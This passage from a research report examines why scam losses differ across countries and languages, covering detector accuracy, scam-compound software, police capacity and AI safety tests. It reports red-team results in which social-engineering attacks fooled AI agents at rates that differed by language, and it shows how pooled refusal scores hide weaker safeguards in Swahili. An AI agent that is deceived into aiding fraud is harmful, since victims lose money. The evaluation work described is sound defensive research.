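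Smaller tests also find large differences between languages, but the ranking changes from test to test. *DeepFense* (2026) compared detectors on 23 languages. With one set of training data, detectors built on one speech model had an error rate of about 15% on Swahili, while those built on two others had an error rate of about 2%. With different training data, every detector did worst on German, with error rates of 29% to 36%. *BabelFake* (2026), which tests detectors on fake video with sound, found no consistently harder language among English, German, Italian, French and Spanish.

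The distance between the training language and the test language may matter more. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured this in South and Southeast Asian languages and found higher error rates for pairs that were further apart. Removing the features that identify the language from the detector's input cut the error rate for distant pairs by up to 22% in relative terms. Training on one language from each region helped so much that also removing those features added little. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) improved detection in five languages missing from SpeechFake's training set, but by less in Japanese, Italian and Korean than in the others.

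*Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) published the first large public collection of codec fakes in Southeast Asian languages for testing detection tools. Codec fakes are speech made by generators that use neural audio compression, as many recent generators do.

Whatever the language, better voice detection would stop only some phone scams, because many scammers speak to victims in their own voices. Spotting those scams requires software that analyzes what the caller says. Legitimate calls, such as a bank's automated reminders, may also use artificial voices.

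### Detecting scam texts, calls and emails

Software that detects scams from their wording needs examples in the right language, and these are scarce in many countries where people lose money most often. Taylor and Robert (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa*, built the first collection of fraudulent texts in Malawi's national language. They gathered messages from phone companies and from staff and students at a university in Blantyre, then enlarged the collection by swapping in synonyms, changing word endings and adding phrases. Two simple classifiers reached over 96% accuracy. The classifiers did worse on messages machine-translated into English, which suggests that running an English filter on translated texts works less well than using a filter built for the local language.

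The 96% probably overstates how well the classifiers would work on people's phones. The researchers added reworded copies of messages before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so versions of the same message could appear in both. Also, half of the messages were fraudulent, a far higher share than people normally receive.

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) has a similar problem, and acknowledges that messages built from templates inflated its scores. Its classifiers worked on English texts, and testing them on Twi, Ga and Dagbani, and on messages that mix a local language with English, remains future work. Mixed messages are common in Ghana, and a filter that handles only one of the languages would miss clues in the other. The study gives no error rate for mixed messages, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would protect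 Ghanaians who write in two languages.

Software that detects scam calls can analyse either the audio or a transcript. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 Turkish conversations, some of them scams, and tested seven language models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on them. The models did better with transcripts than with raw audio. They did about as well with automatic transcripts as with ones a native speaker had corrected, so speech recognition errors don't seem to be the main obstacle in Turkish. That may not hold for languages with worse speech recognition, and 100 conversations are too few to detect small differences.

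#### The same emails in four languages

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues translated 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi to test language models on identical content (*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, 2025). The table shows each model's false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate emails it labelled as phishing.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
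|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

The models caught eight or nine of the nine phishing emails in every language, so language affected false alarms much more than missed scams. But nine phishing emails are too few to detect a moderate fall in the share caught. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 of the 170 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla, a difference far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's increase, from 17 to between 22 and 24, could be chance.

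Translation may have caused some of the false alarms. One of the study's prompts told the models to treat irregular grammar or style as a sign of phishing, and a harmless email can read oddly once translated. The models might wrongly flag fewer emails originally written in Bangla. Newer models have also surpassed all three, so the figures show that a large gap between languages can exist, but not how large it is in current products.

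Researchers have also tested whether scams can deceive AI models, which matters as more people let AI agents read their messages and make payments. *Fraud-R1* (2025) tests models in English and Chinese with several rounds of increasingly persuasive fraud, including impersonation, fake jobs and online relationships. It measures their defence success rate, the share of fraud attempts they withstand, both when they advise a user and when they play a role.

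A newer test, *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), found that AI agents were easier to deceive in Chinese or in English tasks depending on the model. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while attacks on MiniMax-2.7 succeeded 58.1% of the time in Chinese and 39.4% in English. The type of scam mattered too, since attacks that used workplace authority succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The English and Chinese tasks may differ in more than language, but one set of tasks being harder can't explain why the two models had opposite results.

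#### Scams that look like friendship

Some filters miss the costliest scams even in languages where they have plenty of training data. Gressel and colleagues tested three common content filters on 250 conversations for each type of scam, all written by GPT-4.1. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the online-shopping scams. In the romance-baiting conversations, every alert from the three filters was for a harmless message, so the researchers counted the true detection rate as zero. The early stages of this scam are friendly, ordinary conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time would miss them even with better coverage of Hindi or Swahili.

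### Why false alarms decide whether people use a detector

Scams are a small share of all calls, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than true ones. Suppose people in a country receive a million calls, 1,000 of them scams, and there are two detectors, only one of which works well in the local language.

| | Stronger detector (invented) | Weaker detector (invented) |
|---|---|---|
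| Share of scams caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of genuine calls wrongly flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Scams caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Genuine calls wrongly flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| **Alerts that are correct** | **about 1 in 12** | **about 1 in 84** |

Someone who gets ten calls a day would receive a real scam call about once every hundred days. The stronger detector would give them a false warning every ten days or so, and the weaker one every two days. With the weaker detector, most users would get dozens of false warnings, about doctors, couriers and relatives with new numbers, before the first correct one. Many would probably start ignoring the warnings or turn the detector off. It would then catch no scams for them, so the real difference in protection would be closer to 900 against zero than to 900 against 600.

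The company could make the weaker detector less sensitive to reduce false warnings, but it would then catch fewer than 600 scams. A better option is to check fewer calls. If 100,000 of the million calls came from unknown numbers, and these included all 1,000 scams, checking only those calls would cut false alarms to 990 for the stronger detector and 4,950 for the weaker one. Nearly half of the stronger detector's alerts would then be correct, compared with about 1 in 9 of the weaker one's.

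If the Chichewa classifiers' 4% error rate were the same for fraudulent and normal texts, and 1 text in 1,000 were fraudulent, they would wrongly flag about 42 normal texts for every fraud they caught. At the rates Hasan and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4 would wrongly flag about 24,000 of a million emails in English and more than 300,000 in Bangla.

### Where Google offers scam warnings

Google makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and publishes a list of the countries where its scam warnings for calls work. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature runs only on Google's own Pixel phones:

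- in the United States, on the Pixel 6 and later models
- in six European countries (Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain and Italy) and in India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Mexico, on the Pixel 9 and later models, except the cheaper Pixel 9a, which has it only in the United States

The phone must be in one of these countries and have a SIM card from one of them. The list contains no country in Africa or South America, so it leaves out Kenya and South Africa, each of which had the highest share of victims in one of the international surveys. Google has expanded the feature in stages, so newer countries may be missing from the list. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, an early version was open only to English-speaking users in the United States.

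The list is organised by country. It includes India, whose constitution recognises 22 languages, so some Indians with a Pixel 9 may not get warnings in a language they use on the phone.

Google's scam warnings for text messages are available more widely. Scam Detection in Google Messages covers more than 20 countries and several languages, including English, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*.

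Google's design for calls limits false alarms in the way the invented example suggests, by checking only calls that already seem suspicious and never calls with the user's contacts. The software is off by default, and it beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes afterwards to tell both people that it is running. These choices protect privacy, but they limit the software's benefits to people who know about it and accept the beeps.

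For many people in poorer countries, the language of the software is a secondary problem. According to a figure cited by Taylor and Robert, 19% of Africans used the internet on a smartphone in 2024, and scammers in Malawi rely on ordinary text messages and mobile money. A filter that runs on an expensive phone can't protect someone with a basic one. Phone companies could check texts before delivering them, which is one use the Ghanaian study suggests for its classifier.

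### Whether weaker detection leads to larger losses

No known experiment shows that people lose more money to scams when detection tools work less well in their language. The experiments measure how often these tools make mistakes on test recordings and messages. To reduce losses, a tool also has to reach people, warn them before they pay and change what they do.

The best evidence on the last of these steps comes from a laboratory experiment in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), in which participants took a simulated scam call. Some got no warning, some got one warning when the caller asked for financial information, and some got AI predictions of the caller's next words throughout the call. At the point when the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 in the group with AI predictions, and 6.00 and 5.23 in the other two groups (p = 0.039). The participants knew in advance that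 the call might be a scam and had no money at stake. A real victim, who trusts the caller, might ignore the same warning.

A rough calculation suggests that optional phone warnings can't explain much of the difference between countries. Suppose a fifth of adults in each country use a detector, and half of those it warns then refuse to pay. A detector that catches 90% of scams would prevent 9% of losses (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5), and one that catches 60% would prevent 6%. Even if everyone in the second country switched theirs off, the difference would be 9% of losses. By comparison, South Africa's victimisation rate in the 12-country survey was more than three times South Korea's.

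Filters that run automatically for everyone could matter much more. If a phone network blocks 90% of scam texts in one language and 60% in another, scam texts in the second language are four times as likely to get through. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their emails through, so their click rates can't show how many AI-written emails a filter would have stopped. Measuring error rates by language for the filters that phone networks and email services already use would therefore be more informative than further tests of experimental detectors.

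Google's gradual expansion offers a way to measure how the feature affects scam losses. When it reaches a new country, researchers could use bank records from before and after to compare losses among owners of phones that have it with losses among owners of similar phones that don't. Comparing speakers of two languages in one country would be better still, because they would share the same payment system and refund rules. People who switch on the warnings unprompted are probably already more careful with their money, so researchers could randomly choose which users are invited to switch them on.

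## Investigations of scam operations and of the capacity to police them

Experiments can show what AI adds to a scam message, but not how scam gangs use AI or whom they target. Investigators try to find out by interviewing workers from scam operations, taking apart the operations' software and tracing the money. Their work also provides evidence on the last proposed cause, the ability of police to stop scammers and recover money.

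### The UN's estimate for Asia and the Pacific

In July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, an assessment of organised crime in Southeast Asia. UNODC estimated that scam victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, mostly to investment fraud, according to *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), an AFP story in the Singapore newspaper Tabla.

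The story says that losses at least tripled from 2023, but the two estimates only partly support that. UNODC (2024) put 2023 losses at $18 billion to $37 billion. The top of the new range is 3.1 times the old top, and the bottom is 4.9 times the old bottom. But if the true figure was at the top of the range in 2023 and at the bottom in 2025, 2025 losses were only 2.4 times those in 2023. The old estimate also left out Australia and New Zealand, but this explains no more than about a tenth of the increase, even if true losses in both countries were three times what people reported. Australia's official total for 2025 was about US$1.4 billion.

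News accounts of the UNODC report give its totals but don't explain how they were calculated. Any such total has to combine police figures that cover different crimes and allow for victims who never report. According to Tabla, China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses in the region, "billions of dollars" each. Unless China alone reported tens of billions, the reported losses add up to far less than $88 billion, so much of the estimate is probably an allowance for unreported losses. That allowance depends heavily on the share of losses that UNODC assumed victims report.

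GASA's estimate of $136.5 billion for 13 Asian markets comes from asking people what they lost, so it needs no allowance for unreported crime but has all the weaknesses of an online panel. It covers scams of every kind, including small local ones, and a different set of countries from UNODC's estimate. GASA has surveyed Pakistan, for example, which is outside UNODC's region, while UNODC includes Australia and New Zealand. The two totals are fairly close, but with so many differences between the estimates, that doesn't confirm either.

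News stories and essays often present UNODC's figures as the income of Southeast Asian gangs. The $37 billion for 2023 is the upper estimate of what victims in the region lost to scammers based anywhere. It differs from the gangs' income because victims in the region also lose money to local swindlers, and the gangs take money from victims elsewhere. *The AI Paradox* (Manantan, 2026), an essay on scams in Southeast Asia, nevertheless attributes the whole sum to groups operating from Southeast Asia. DW, the German broadcaster, describes $114 billion as losses caused by scam centres. UN News (2026) says that Americans reported losing $10 billion in 2024 to operations based in Southeast Asia. That would be about 60% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, but the FBI's figure for cryptocurrency investment fraud, the gangs' main business, was only about $6.5 billion. The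 $10 billion must therefore include other crimes or unreported losses.

### Who runs the compounds, and where

*Countering Digital Deception* (Pytlak, Eyler and Weatherby, 2025), a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, compares how seven countries respond to scams. It traces scam compounds to the pandemic, when travel restrictions kept gamblers away from casinos and hotels in Southeast Asia. Criminal groups that had spent billions on these buildings then used them for online fraud.

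DW reports that Chinese syndicates are the main organisers of the scams and run compounds in border areas and special economic zones of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, cites a figure of at least 300,000 workers in the part of Southeast Asia that has about three-quarters of the known compounds. Koroleva (2026) reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* that the workers come from at least 80 countries and territories and that recruiters move them through hubs in Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

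The gangs at first targeted mostly Chinese speakers, then people all over the world. Weak policing in Myanmar therefore exposes both Canadians and Kenyans to more scams, so it can't by itself explain why Kenyans lose money more often. A country can also have large losses but few victims. South Korea is one of the three places with the largest reported losses in the UN report, but it had the smallest share of victims in the 12-country survey by Houtti and colleagues. Investment scams take large sums from few people, and South Koreans report scams to the authorities more than most.

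Raids have displaced the industry more than they have shrunk it. A crackdown in Myanmar in early 2025, which DW says Beijing pushed for, freed about 7,000 workers, or roughly 2% of the 300,000. Raids in Cambodia drove gangs to more remote places, and by July 2026 many had moved into villas and other smaller properties, according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). A UNODC analyst told reporters that "none of the operations stopped" and that Cambodian police now found them much harder to catch. Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to suspected compounds across its border in February 2025, but at least one kept running.

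Some gangs have left Southeast Asia. McPherson, reporting on the UN assessment for Reuters, lists East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa as destinations. UNODC says gangs look for countries with weak regulation, and calls corruption the "primary enabler" of this kind of crime in Southeast Asia. Some workers freed in raids have taken their skills home to criminal networks in Africa and the Balkans. An Associated Press story in Fortune described Nigeria as a hot spot in 2025, with many arrests.

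*Scam centres* (2026), by GI-TOC, a Geneva-based network that studies organised crime, credits police with seizing billions of dollars and breaking up major networks. It also expects many newcomers, because the business is easy to enter and very profitable. If operations settle in African countries, they could raise exposure to fraud there by recruiting people who know local languages and payment habits. So far there is evidence of arrests and relocation, but not of more African victims.

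### Software made for scam compounds

The most detailed evidence on AI in scam compounds comes from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates crime and conflict. For *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) worked with an Associated Press reporter to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and identify the software they used. C4ADS then examined two sets of tools using their code, websites, Telegram channels and company records.

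One tool, KT Smart Translation, lets an operator log in to accounts on 14 platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, and write to several targets at once in different languages. It translates each message with Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or the Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. It also records the chats and can translate them into Chinese for Chinese-speaking supervisors. A chatbot built on GPT-4 helps operators pose as professionals such as engineers or traders. It retains the facts an operator gives it about a profession and suggests replies that sound like someone in that job.

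The program's menus come in more than a dozen languages, mostly from Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Horn of Africa. Targets never see the menus, so the languages indicate where the makers expected workers to come from. AI translation has therefore changed whom gangs can hire as well as whom they can target.

The second set, 007TG, included a program called SCRM Champion that treats victims much as a sales team treats customers. A 2024 job advert for an engineer to build it specified a system that showed whether a colleague had already contacted a target. The finished program could also transfer targets between operators. It scored the emotional tone of targets' replies, and managers could use these scores to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. Another program, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of workers' computers and produced AI reports on their behaviour. Its code could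 call more than 20 AI models and services, so a gang that lost access to one could switch to another.

C4ADS shows that the software could do these things and that scammers used it, but not how much more money they made with it. C4ADS couldn't identify the models SCRM Champion used, because its code was encrypted, or tell whether CloudSeven's monitoring component used AI. The companies presented their products as tools for Chinese exporters, and Alibaba's cloud marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. C4ADS thinks the makers were probably targeting criminals, because they sold through Telegram, took cryptocurrency and offered ways to hide the user's identity. The 007TG business closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had disabled its servers. Some of its web pages then redirected visitors to a similar tool whose website Chinese authorities had seized.

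Pytlak and colleagues cite a UNODC finding that deepfake content linked to fraud in Southeast Asia rose by 600% in early 2024. Like the Maldives' 2,100%, this figure is hard to interpret without the number of cases behind it.

### What AI developers see

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they find on their services. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The choice of languages is some of the best evidence for the conjecture that cheap automation exposes poorer people to more scams, since Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole are mainly spoken in poor countries. However, the messages could also have been meant for emigrants in richer countries. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that used several AI models, including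 its own Claude, to write emotionally convincing messages for romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, and the scammers' targets included people in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

AI companies' reports on scams draw on their own logs, so the companies know that someone used AI, which victims rarely do. But each company sees only its own service and decides which cases to publish, and no company has logs of a gang that runs an open model on its own computers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. That estimate compares numbers of uses rather than amounts of harm, and one scam that takes someone's whole pension can do more harm than many successful checks prevent.

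### Did a national language protect Japan?

A common claim is that Japan was hard for foreign scammers to reach because few could write natural Japanese, and that AI translation has removed this protection. Proofpoint, an email-security company, made this argument in early 2024. It reported that email fraud attempts on organisations rose 35% in Japan and 31% in South Korea in 2023, and suggested that generative AI had helped attackers overcome the language barrier. Proofpoint sells protection against such emails, and its data begin too late to show how much fraud the barrier used to prevent.

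Japan's National Police Agency has long counted "special fraud", in which callers pose as relatives, officials or companies. In 2023 it began counting investment and romance scams on social media separately.

| | Special fraud | Investment and romance scams on social media |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ¥56.6 billion | no separate count |
| 2021 | ¥28.2 billion | no separate count |
| 2022 | ¥37.1 billion | no separate count |
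| 2023 | ¥45.3 billion | ¥45.5 billion |
| 2024 | about ¥72 billion | about ¥127 billion |

The Japanese language never protected people from scammers who spoke it. Losses to special fraud were higher in 2014, long before chatbots could write good Japanese, than in 2022 or 2023. The latest rise also began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, because losses grew by nearly a third in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

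Social media scams fit the claim better. Compounds run this kind of scam, it depends on weeks of written conversation, and reported losses nearly tripled in a year. But three points weaken the link to AI. Part of the growth may come from police and victims getting used to a new category. Many of these scams began with adverts that falsely used Japanese celebrities, which needed little translation. Gangs could also hire Japanese speakers. In April 2023, Japanese police arrested 19 Japanese men flown home from Cambodia on suspicion of running phone scams against people in Japan.

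Machine translation also improved gradually. Google introduced much better Japanese translation in 2016, DeepL added Japanese in 2020, and KT Smart Translation still offered both services alongside ChatGPT. If translation quality alone had determined Japan's exposure, losses should have started to climb well before 2022, but they halved between 2014 and 2021.

Gangs still pay for language skills. Tabla reports that recruiters advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Translation software handles most of these languages well, so gangs evidently need people for something it does badly, such as long phone calls or the final request for money. The job advert for SCRM Champion also suggests that translation software has limits. Its requirements included a feature to translate messages back into the original language and a way for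 a person to check a translation before sending it.

Machine translation has probably helped scammers more with opening messages than with the rest of the scam, so in the loss formula it would raise exposure more than the share of responders who pay. Gangs seem to hire fluent staff mainly for richer markets, since German, Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian speakers live almost entirely in rich countries. People in poorer countries may therefore get more automated messages and fewer skilled human callers.

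Researchers could test the claim by comparing languages that translation software began to handle at different times. If translation matters, losses to text-based scams from abroad should rise soon after translation improves in each language, while losses to phone scams by local gangs should not.

### Measuring enforcement capacity

Governments and researchers often describe a country's police as strong or weak without saying what they mean. Five quantities would make the comparison concrete:

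- specialist fraud investigators per 100,000 people
- minutes from a victim's report until a bank freezes the money
- prosecutions per 1,000 reports
- the share of stolen money recovered
- the share of requests from foreign police that a force answers, and how quickly

Few countries publish all five. Pytlak and colleagues mostly record whether a country has a given institution or law, which is a poor measure of capacity. For example, of the seven countries they cover, only the Philippines and the United States lack a specialised agency for scams, although the FBI has far more investigators than the police in most countries.

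Britain's 2023 fraud strategy promised 400 new posts for specialist investigators, or about 0.6 per 100,000 people. Rich countries also report shortages. Pytlak and colleagues describe difficulty staffing cybercrime units in Canada, where police may not take a case if the loss is below a certain amount. They also describe local police in the United States telling victims that they could not handle cryptocurrency cases.

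INTERPOL's *Africa Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2025* describes much more basic gaps. In its survey of African member countries, 95% reported inadequate training, too few resources or a lack of specialised tools. Only 30% had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 29% had a repository for digital evidence. Police forces have a reason to overstate their need for support, but they would find it harder to misreport whether a reporting system exists. Without one, official figures will understate losses, and no one can alert a bank quickly.

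Singapore's Anti-Scam Command has bank staff working alongside the police and works with more than 80 institutions, so an officer can trace and freeze money without waiting for a formal request. Thailand has a national hotline, and a 2023 decree lets banks suspend a suspicious transaction for seven days. These facts don't show how soon after a payment the money is frozen, which is the measure that matters. In the Brazilian case described earlier, the first mule accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes, so a seven-day suspension that started an hour after the payment would catch only what was left.

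Manantan writes that Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines have "kill switch" mechanisms that stop suspicious transactions. Pytlak and colleagues describe Singapore's as a button that customers use to suspend their own accounts. It helps people who already suspect a scam, but it is not evidence of how fast the police act.

Published recovery rates differ mainly because their denominators differ. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre tried to freeze $848 million in about 3,000 cases and froze $562 million, or 66%. These were selected cases, and the frozen money was only about 3% of all losses reported to the centre that year. India's home ministry said in late 2024 that its helpline had saved about 34 billion rupees since 2021, while people had reported losing roughly 332 billion rupees over about the same period.

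| | Share frozen or recovered | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 66% | money in cases where the FBI tried a freeze |
| United States, 2024 | about 3% | all losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre |
| Britain, after October 2024 | 16% | eligible losses to authorised payment fraud |
| India, 2021 to 2024 | about 10% | losses reported to the national system |
| Brazil, 2025 | 9% | accepted fraud reports on Pix |

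India and Brazil are poorer than Britain and the United States, but their recovery rates fall between the British rate and the lower American one. The FBI's total includes much cryptocurrency and money sent abroad, which are harder to freeze than domestic transfers, so the table can't show that Indian police are better at recovering money than American police. It suggests that a central helpline connected to the banks can make up for some of the difference in resources. No comparable rate is available for Kenya or Nigeria.

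Most counts of arrests come from short, coordinated operations. UNICRI cites an INTERPOL operation in Africa that led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million, and another in the Middle East and North Africa that led to 201 arrests. The African operation recovered about $6,600 per arrest, and the FBI froze roughly 130 times the operation's total in 2024. Neither operation's figures include how many suspects were convicted or how many scams victims had reported, so they can't be used to calculate conviction rates or arrests per reported scam.

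Low reporting limits what prosecutions can achieve even in rich countries. Pytlak and colleagues report that British victims take only 14% of fraud cases to the police or the national reporting centre. If police solved one in ten of those, which would be a very good result for fraud, they would solve 1.4% of all cases.

**Requests from abroad.** This may be the most important of the five, because the victim, the mule account and the scammer are often in three different countries, but it has the least data. In INTERPOL's African survey, 86% of countries said their capacity for international cooperation needed improvement. Manantan finds that Southeast Asia still has no common mechanism for sharing information in real time, although most of its governments have strengthened their own laws. UN News reports that governments and companies agreed at a summit in Vienna in March 2026 to work more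 closely on shared intelligence and joint investigations. Publishing the number of requests received and answered would help show whether they are doing so.

#### Does more capacity mean lower losses?

Singapore's strong capacity to police scams has not kept its losses low. It has a dedicated police command, banks and phone companies that cooperate closely with it, and several anti-scam laws. Yet its police recorded about S$1.1 billion in losses in 2024, or roughly US$135 per resident, nearly three times the official figures per head for the United States and Australia in 2025. Better reporting may explain part of the gap, and Singaporeans are also rich and do most of their banking online.

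Criminals adapted to Singapore's measures against scam calls. Pytlak and colleagues report a 97% fall in calls from abroad that faked a Singaporean number. But the number of local mobile lines used in scams and other cybercrimes quadrupled between 2021 and 2023 as criminals got around the blocks, and total losses kept rising.

Australia is a more hopeful example. Reported losses there fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, and its phone companies blocked about 456 million scam calls and 414 million scam texts in 2024. But the blocking began before 2022, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of the National Anti-Scam Centre and the banks. Neither country can be compared with a similar one that took none of these measures. Enforcement could be a major cause of the gap between rich and poor countries, but the available figures on capacity are too imprecise to measure its effect.

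### Scam adverts and the platforms that carry them

Many scams begin with an advert, and the company that sells the space can stop the advert before anyone sees it. Platforms don't apply the same checks everywhere. Australia, for example, blocks fake financial adverts by requiring platforms to check that financial advertisers are on a government list. Platforms don't have to do this in countries without such a rule.

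Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one document that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. It banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. According to the documents, Meta also planned to concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon.

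Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. It also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The $16 billion also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it is too high as a measure of scams alone.

A second Reuters report, in December 2025, described how Meta responded when Japanese regulators were considering a rule that would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to the documents, Meta staff worked out which terms the regulators were likely to search for in its public library of adverts, ran those searches themselves and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Meta then used the tactic in other countries. According to the same documents, verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue,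 and Meta's policy was to verify everyone only where the law required it. Meta replied that deleting adverts from the library also removes them from its platforms, so a cleaner library means fewer scams.

Deleting the adverts that came up in searches for regulators' terms could have protected some Japanese users and also made the library look cleaner than the platform. The reports give a plausible reason why people in some countries see more scam adverts than people in others. Countries with strong regulators can impose costs on Meta, while a small, poor market has little leverage. Strict checks in one country may also send scammers elsewhere, because an advertiser turned away there can still target users in a country without the rule.

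The documents don't include exposure rates by country, so they can't show how large the effect is. Pytlak and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Facebook and Instagram accounted for nearly half of the scam complaints linked to Zelle payments. Similar figures for several countries, from banks that record where each scam began, would show whether stricter advertiser checks reduce losses.

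### Which cases reach the record

Investigations cover only the scams that someone chose to look into. C4ADS studied the tools its interviewees used, and UNODC follows groups in the region where it has staff. Arrest totals rise when the police make more effort, so if Nigeria reports many arrests, it may have more scammers than its neighbours or more active police.

Databases of AI incidents are also biased because most of their entries come from news stories. A scam usually enters such a database only if a journalist covers it, mentions AI, and publishes in a language that the database's editors or software read. Two countries with the same number of AI-enabled scams could therefore have different numbers of entries.

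| | Country E (invented) | Country F (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled scams | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the press covers | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those stories that mention AI | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those in English | 100% | 10% |
| **Entries in the database** | **50** | **1** |

Country E appears to have 50 times as many AI-enabled scams as Country F. Most of the gap comes from language, and the rest from how much the press covers fraud and how readily it mentions AI. Counting entries per person or tracking them over time would not remove the bias. Entries for Country F could rise just because an English-language news site opened there.

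The cases that do get into the database are also unusual. Journalists prefer large sums, famous faces and new technology, so the Arup video call received worldwide coverage, while a $50 mobile-money scam in Malawi would probably receive none. A database built from such coverage can show that a method exists and how it works. Searching local-language news and court records in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia would make it less skewed, but it would still miss scams that no one reported.

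## How AI safety evaluations could cover fraud outside Western settings

Investigators learn about an AI-enabled scam after someone has lost money, but developers can look for the risk before they release a model by asking it to help with fraud and counting how often it refuses. Government institutes run similar tests on models that people already use. The published tests rarely involve the payment systems and institutions that scammers exploit in countries such as Kenya or Brazil, so a good score doesn't show that a model is safe there.

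### What developers test

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* include testing for misuse such as fraud. The basic test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 consists of single messages that cover 16 policy areas. The messages are in English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that got no harmful help and the share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model wrongly refused, called the over-refusal rate.

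When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 alone, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. On claude.ai, where it also receives standing instructions from Anthropic, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the legitimate ones. The seven languages tested include English, which is spoken in Kenya, but not Swahili or Brazil's main language, Portuguese.

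Scams that depend on weeks of conversation need a longer test. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fake user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and Anthropic grades the whole conversation against a rubric for the type of harm. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran 98 such cases in 10 risk areas, repeating each case ten times. Ten runs of one case are less informative than ten different cases, so the results are imprecise. For suicide and self-harm, for example, the margin of error was 11 percentage points. A fraud test of that size would probably miss a ten-point gap between two languages.

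OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that use difficult conversations from real use. The main measure is the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions stay within company policy. OpenAI picked cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to carry out fraud with software tools. Real conversations make the tests realistic, but a scam common in a country with few ChatGPT users would seldom appear among them.

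Developers know that safety training can work less well outside English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of this for lower-resource languages and for messages that mix languages. But its advice covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, not fraud.

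### How one score hides a weak language

Suppose 98% of a test's prompts are in English, and the model refuses 98% of them. The remaining 2% are in Swahili, and the model refuses 80% of those. The pooled refusal rate is:

**0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 80% = 97.6%**

A scammer who writes in Swahili gets help 20% of the time, compared with 2% in English, but the pooled score is only 0.4 points below the English one. Even if the model refused nothing in Swahili, the pooled score would still be 96%. Anthropic's margin of error for the 94.67% figure is 0.73 points, so a change of 0.4 points would look like random variation.

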